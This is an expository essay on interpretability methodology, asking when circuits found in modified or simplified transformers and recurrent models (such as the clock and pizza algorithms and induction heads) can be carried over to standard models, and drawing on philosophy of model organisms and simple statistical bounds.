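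*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) changed one component at a time in one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and equal-sized memories. The table gives the share of correct answers with 32 pairs.

| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution | Best without, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

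Tuning recovers most of the loss in Gated DeltaNet, the type of linear attention in Qwen3.5, but almost none in Mamba-2. The Mamba-2 result does not refute Okpekpe and Orvieto, because Boesch and Wee used their own implementation, which learns less well than the official one.

A component can therefore make a mechanism easier to learn without being necessary for it. Researchers should tune a modified model's learning rate separately from the standard model's before concluding that the modified model cannot form a particular circuit.

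### Two ways to add on a circle

Changing the attention layer can also change how a network does arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so sums wrap around to 0 after 58. One network had standard attention, and the other had constant attention, whose weights did not depend on the input.

Both networks placed the numbers on circles:

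$$E_a = \big(\cos(wa),\, \sin(wa)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

where *k* is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. The standard network uses the clock algorithm, which adds the two angles, as in "three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock". This requires multiplying the inputs, because cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) equals cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and attention can be used to multiply.

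The constant-attention network uses what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm. It averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. That takes an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily. For each possible answer *c*, the two algorithms give these logits:

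$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The clock and pizza logits are both highest at the correct sum, but the pizza logit shrinks when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. It got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% when restricted to three. The clock network got 100% with three.

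The extra factor lets researchers tell the algorithms apart without tracing a circuit. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, while the clock formula explained 75%. Zhong and colleagues also compared how each logit responds to small changes in one input and in the other. The two responses were 99% similar in the pizza network but only 33% similar in the clock network, because the clock algorithm uses multiplication, which makes the effect of each input depend on the other.

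"The Clock and the Pizza" varied the strength of attention between uniform and standard attention in networks trained on modular addition. The networks switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as attention strength and network width changed. Some used several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used neither algorithm.

Constant attention lets researchers treat the whole network as an MLP, which simplifies analysis, but it also changes the algorithm the network learns. Anyone who studied the simplified network in place of the standard one would have been wrong about which algorithm the standard one uses.

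### A description that fits both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4.

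Because 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a network can approximate this method. In Zhong and colleagues' own pizza network, one group of neurons has a frequency of 15, so its activity repeats about every 3.9 numbers (59/15). A neuron in this group that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The group therefore favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. Other groups favour sets with different spacings, and the correct answer is where these sets overlap. Neurons in a clock network show the same pattern.

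Sun and Toneva proved that a coarse enough description fits any two models with equal outputs. The description here is more informative because it predicts which numbers activate a neuron, but it doesn't predict that nearly opposite numbers will get low logits in only one of the networks. Predicting when a network will make mistakes still requires distinguishing between the clock and pizza algorithms.

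### Group composition

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining means doing one rearrangement after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on several groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them:

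1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply by ρ(*c*⁻¹) and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when *c* = *ab*, because the product is then the identity matrix.

The map ρ is called a representation, and each group has a limited number of basic ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the final score is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the clock's logit.

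In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements of five items, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the remaining variation left the loss unchanged. Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks with different architectures and on different groups. But which representations a network used, how many, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed and training settings. They use the term "weak universality" to mean that networks share a general principle but differ in their particular circuits.

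Zhong and colleagues' later result is a reason for caution about this shared algorithm. The clock formula explained 75% of the variation in a pizza circle's logits even though it lacks the factor that distinguishes the two algorithms. A difference between networks could therefore also go undetected at a fit of 84.8%. Chughtai and colleagues have further evidence from weights and ablations, but checking whether the logits also depend on how *a* and *b* are related would be a more direct test.

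### What predicts a change of mechanism

Networks tend to use whichever suitable operation their design makes easy. Two attention layers can pass along the previous token, but smeared keys and short convolutions make it available within a single layer. Input-dependent attention helps a network multiply, while networks that rely on ReLU neurons alone tend to use absolute values.

A modification seems most likely to affect a circuit when it changes the operations that circuit depends on. Removing LayerNorm or replacing GELU leaves the route from one token to the next unchanged, so induction will probably still rely on previous-token heads. Replacing attention layers with linear ones changes that route. However, how easily an architecture can implement an algorithm doesn't fully explain what a network learns. Mamba writes associations one position later than necessary, and networks trained on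 the same group use different representations depending on the random seed.

Researchers could use Arora and colleagues' restoration test to check these predictions in hybrid models, where most layers have no attention patterns. They would need to restore activity at both the value and the token after it, and both inside layers and between them. Otherwise they could miss Mamba-style induction and conclude that the model does no induction.

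## Deciding which findings may be carried over

The restoration test works for induction because researchers already know its steps. But they build modified models mainly to discover mechanisms that nobody has described yet. A researcher who wants to apply such a discovery to standard transformers might argue as follows:

1. The mechanisms known from standard transformers, such as induction heads and name-mover heads, also occur in the modified model.
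2. These known mechanisms are a fair sample of all the mechanisms that transformers use.
3. So a new mechanism found in the modified model probably occurs in standard transformers too.

Both premises are doubtful, and the conclusion would not follow even if they were true. The evidence that known mechanisms recur in modified transformers is incomplete, because nobody has looked for induction, name-mover, S-inhibition and successor heads one by one in the same modified model. At least one known mechanism does not recur, since confidence neurons lose their effect without LayerNorm.

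### Checking in the wrong direction

Most known mechanisms come from standard models, and the first premise is that the modified model has them too. The conclusion requires the reverse, that mechanisms found in the modified model also exist in standard ones. Suppose a standard model uses 100 mechanisms, and a modified model uses the same 100 plus 50 produced by its unusual design. Every known mechanism then recurs in the modified model, but a third of the modified model's mechanisms are missing from the standard one. One-layer induction with smeared keys is a small example of such an extra mechanism.

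Better evidence would come from mechanisms that researchers first found in a modified model and then looked for in standard ones. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in attention-only models, are the clearest success. The bracket-counting circuit is another candidate, but the main evidence that it carries over is that dense models also fail on long lists. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and a mechanism that carried over is more likely to become well known than one that didn't.

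### Why the known mechanisms are not a fair sample

Researchers know about induction heads partly because they are easy to find. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that their function concerns sequences of tokens, the units a model works with, rather than a concept supplied by people. Tracking earlier sequences also obviously helps predict the next token. Trott studied previous-token heads because they are simple and useful enough to appear even in small models. Mechanisms like these should survive most modifications, so their survival is weak evidence that rarer or more complicated mechanisms will too.

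A sample of known mechanisms leaves out the cases that matter most, because it contains only mechanisms that researchers could find without modifying the model. Modified models are meant to reveal the rest. If a dense model spreads a computation over thousands of neurons, probably nobody has described it, and a sparse model may also have to do that computation differently.

Researchers also choose their models for convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) lists short generation times, easy upkeep and a large body of existing knowledge among biologists' usual reasons for choosing an animal. GPT-2 small is popular for similar reasons. Trott adds that even the full set of available models is a poor sample of possible ones, because commercial and research interests determined which models exist.

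### What four successes out of four show

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the known mechanisms were a random sample. If a fraction *f* of all mechanisms fail to recur, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all recur is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *f* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For four mechanisms, the fourth root of 0.05 is 0.47, so the bound is 1 − 0.47, or 53%. The table also includes two cases with one failure, where the bound is the value of *f* that would give at most one failure only 5% of the time.

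| Mechanisms that recur | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 78% |
| 4 of 4 | 53% |
| 4 of 5 | 66% |
| 30 of 30 | about 10% |
| 29 of 30 | 15% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |

The 53% is the highest failure rate that four successes don't rule out, not the most likely one. Someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would now give the next mechanism a one-in-six chance of failing. Those odds may be good enough for choosing what to study next, but they are weak support for a claim about standard transformers.

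The calculation also assumes that the mechanisms recur independently. Induction heads usually depend on previous-token heads, and GPT-2 small's IOI circuit uses both. If four such mechanisms provide only as much information as two independent ones, the bound rises to 78%.

A larger sample would not make up for the lack of random selection. If thirty out of thirty easy mechanisms carried over, the failure rate for easy mechanisms would be at most about 10%, but the rate for difficult ones could still be anything. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls generalizing from observed cases in this way enumerative induction and considers it risky for the same reason, since a drug may have the same effect in many animals and a different one in humans.

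### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists who test a substance on rats to learn what it does to people need some reason to think that rats are similar enough. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains a difficulty with this that the philosopher Daniel Steel describes in *Across the Boundaries*. To show that the rat is a suitable model, researchers would already have to know how the substance works in humans, in which case they wouldn't need the rat.

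Steel rejects carrying findings over by default unless there is a known reason not to. Trott explains that this default would make extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least. According to *Models and mechanisms*, any account of extrapolation must explain how an inference can be sound even though the model and the target differ in relevant ways, and how researchers can tell that a model is suitable when they know little about the target.

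Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare only the stages where an important difference is likely. The main example is aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. In humans, exposure is associated with a higher risk of cancer, but a controlled experiment would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break aflatoxins down. The first phase is similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. This made the rat the better model, although nobody had traced the whole process in humans.

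The way a transformer was modified suggests where it may differ from the standard model. In GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the likely differences are in anything that acts through LayerNorm's rescaling and in heads that attended to the first token before LayerNorm was removed. Someone who finds a new circuit in that model should first compare those parts with their counterparts in the original GPT-2.

Finding a bottleneck can reduce the work further. If earlier stages affect the output only through one later stage, researchers need to compare only what happens from that stage on. The S-inhibition heads look like a bottleneck in the IOI circuit because they carry the signal about the repeated name to the name-movers, but some information may bypass them. Any head in a transformer can write directly to any later one, and GPT-2 medium's negative head gets its information by a partly separate route.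 Researchers can test for a bottleneck by fixing the S-inhibition heads' output and changing which name is repeated. If the answer still changes, the information has another route, and they have to compare that route as well.

The same mechanism can have different effects depending on what surrounds it. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Six volunteers had a severe immune reaction to one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated, even though the part of the target receptor outside the cell is identical in monkeys and humans. A likely explanation is that the human cells that drove the reaction have the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cells lack it. Similarly, ablating the same mechanism in two transformers can have different effects because of backup heads.

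### Ancestry and agreement among models

Biologists also rely on common ancestry. If related species share a trait, they probably inherited it, and another descendant of the same ancestor probably has it too. Similarly, GPT-2 without LayerNorm started with GPT-2's heads and was trained for only a few hundred more steps, which is a reason to expect similar circuits even before testing. This reason doesn't apply to OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which inherited nothing from a standard model. It applies less strongly to the sparse-attention version of GPT-2, which also started from GPT-2 but was trained for much longer.

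Researchers can also look for the same result in models that differ from the target in unrelated ways. If a circuit appears in a model without LayerNorm, in one with bilinear layers and in one with sparse weights, no single modification is likely to have produced it. This works only if the models would go wrong for different reasons. Sparse weights and sparse attention both favour small circuits, so finding a small circuit with both methods is almost no evidence that the circuit is small in standard transformers. Finding the same order of steps with both would be more informative.

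### A working rule

None of these strategies settles how similar a modified model has to be to a standard one. Neuroscientists who use neural networks as models of the brain have the same problem, and two papers propose basing the standard on how much animals differ from one another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) first finds the strictest kind of mapping that still translates accurately between the neural responses of different animals. It then uses the same kind of mapping between the network and an animal, in both directions, to test how well the network "can masquerade as a typical subject". *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) suggests, as a further goal, that networks trained from different seeds should vary as much as animals of one species do.

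Most thresholds in transformer research serve other purposes. Xu's threshold for a primary cause applies within a single model. Trott lists five ways mechanisms can correspond (function, position, timing during training, relations to other components, and location in weight or activation space) but sets no cutoff for any of them. Congruity comes closest to a test for carrying findings over, because it has a built-in baseline.

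The following rule combines these ideas. It is a synthesis proposed here, and none of these works states it in this form:

A modified model is representative for a claim if it differs from standard models no more than they differ from one another, when compared at the level of similarity the claim requires.

The rule applies to one claim at a time. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a similar view of animals that stand in for humans, which need to match humans only in the processes under study. Whether a claim carries over can depend on its level of detail. Sun and Toneva conclude from their congruity scores that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on IOI, so interpreting the smaller one is enough. But Tigges and colleagues found duplicate-token heads only in the larger model's circuit. Someone who studied only the smaller model would be right about the larger one's main stages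 but wrong about which heads detect the repeated name.

The rule has some weaknesses:

- **Wide variation makes it easy to pass.** If standard models disagree about something, a modified model can fall within their range without showing what is true of standard models in general. The claim itself therefore has to hold across standard models before anyone can carry it over.
- **The comparison group affects the result.** Ten seeds of one design give a narrower range than ten models from different developers. A claim about GPT-2 needs the first kind of group, and a claim about transformers in general needs the second.
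- **A small study may miss a real difference.** Researchers need to show that the difference is small, which takes more evidence than failing to find one.
- **Too little variation can also be a problem.** Standard models might solve a task in three ways while every sparse model uses the same one. The sparse models would pass, but they would represent only some of the standard ones.

The argument is also still circular. Researchers can't measure how much standard models vary in a mechanism that nobody has found in them, but they can measure it for similar known mechanisms and assume that the new one behaves like those. This assumes less than the original argument did, because it covers one kind of claim rather than every mechanism in the model.

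### Claim one: a type of head exists

Claims that a type of head exists are the easiest to carry over, because they hold most consistently across standard models. Trott measured attention to the previous token in 36 Pythia runs, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At every size, heads with this pattern tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Growth curves from pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were not. The layer where the heads formed varied more, and in the smallest model it tended to be layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed.

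A modified model whose previous-token heads appear after two billion tokens is within the range of this baseline, whichever of those layers they are in. If they took 50 billion tokens, the model would be far outside it. The comparison should use standard models of the same size, because Trott also found that larger models develop these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. He measured only attention, so a claim about what the heads contribute to predictions would need a similar baseline for the effects of ablation.

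The finding of induction heads in the sparse-attention GPT-2 may be carried over to the original model, at least judging by attention patterns. Draye and colleagues report that the nine heads the sparse model needs to copy a sequence of letters show the usual induction pattern, more cleanly than the heads in the original.

### Claim two: a circuit has certain steps

Steps are harder to carry over because they involve both what each component does and which others it influences. For IOI, the step scores of Tigges and colleagues, which were mostly above 50% in Pythia, can serve as a baseline. A modified model whose S-inhibition heads accounted for 60% of the influence on its name-movers would be in line with Pythia, while a figure of 10% would probably mean that the circuit has a different middle step. The baseline is limited because it comes from one model family with one training run per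 size, and Xu's twelve comparisons give some reason to expect more variation across families.

Nobody has calculated these scores for a modified model. The 40% to 50% overlap between the most important heads in GPT-2 and its sparse-attention version is not a substitute, because the same head can take part in different steps.

Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers, one standard and one with sparse attention, to add two-digit numbers. In the sparse model, the first layer attends to the digits to be added, and the second attends to the carried digit only when there is one. The standard model also gets the right answers, but it spreads its attention over the whole sum, so its steps are hard to see. It may or may not compute the carry in the same order. The sparse model's attention patterns suggest a precise hypothesis to test in the standard model, but they alone do not show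 that the hypothesis is true there.

### Claim three: a circuit has a certain size

Claims about circuit size are the least likely to carry over. The sparse-attention GPT-2 has smaller circuits than the original because its training was designed to produce them. Draye and colleagues also needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model when they traced how features influence one another.

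On IOI and similar tasks, the reduction in circuit size was no larger than the differences among the ten Pythia-160M runs, although the two were measured differently. The rule still doesn't justify carrying the number over to ordinary models, because they have no single circuit size for it to apply to. For a model that started as GPT-2, a copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way is also a fairer baseline than models trained from other seeds.

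Findings about circuit size might still be useful as limits. In the aflatoxin research, the poison caused less of a certain kind of DNA damage in rats than in humans, so Steel could treat the effect in rats as a minimum for humans. Similarly, if a method reliably shrinks circuits, the size of the sparse circuit suggests a minimum size for the standard one. Researchers would have to show that the method is reliable on circuits they can measure in both models, because weight-sparse models did not all have smaller circuits on every task in Drori's replication.

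### When to test the standard model directly

Steel's problem arises because experiments on people are dangerous, but ablating a head in GPT-2 carries no such risk. Testing a mechanism is also usually much easier than discovering it. Once someone has found a new type of head in a modified model and written a test for it, they can score all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with little work. If the test and an ablation both succeed, the claim about GPT-2 small no longer depends on the modified model. A claim about standard transformers in general still requires an inference from some standard models to others, but this is safer than inferring from a modified model.

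Direct testing is not always possible. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, and some findings have no clear counterpart to test, such as the function of a single weight in a sparse model or an attention pattern in a model whose layers mostly use linear attention. In those cases, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence and should describe the finding as a hypothesis.

There may also be too many findings to test individually. Suppose researchers describe 500 circuits in a weight-sparse model. They could draw 30 at random and look for each one in a dense model. If they find all 30, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the 500 are missing from the dense model. The calculation is the same as before, but its assumptions hold here because the researchers drew the sample themselves and started from the modified model's mechanisms.

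The test has to suit the model, because a search for one pattern could miss a mechanism that is present in another form. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu reports that the procedure for finding induction heads works across model families, but the attention pattern that identifies the most important heads for a task like IOI does not carry over.

### When a missing mechanism is informative

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recounts that researchers first tested compactin, the earliest statin, on rats. It had almost no effect on their cholesterol, and the company effectively dropped it. Akira Endo and colleagues kept studying the drug and found that the rat liver responds to the blocked enzyme by making more of it. Compactin later worked in dogs and monkeys. Backup name-movers can hide a mechanism through similar compensation.

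Before drawing conclusions from a mechanism's absence in a modified model, researchers should confirm that the model can do the task, that the same test finds the mechanism in standard models, and how often standard models have it. If six of ten standard runs have the mechanism, a standard run would lack it about 40% of the time, so its absence from one modified model means little. If the modification had no effect, five independently trained modified models would all lack the mechanism only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

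An absence is most useful when researchers can explain it. Biologists sometimes study animals that do not develop a human disease to learn what protects them. Similarly, GPT-2 without LayerNorm is not representative of the original model in one respect, because its confidence neurons fail. That failure helped Baroni and colleagues confirm how those neurons work in the original.
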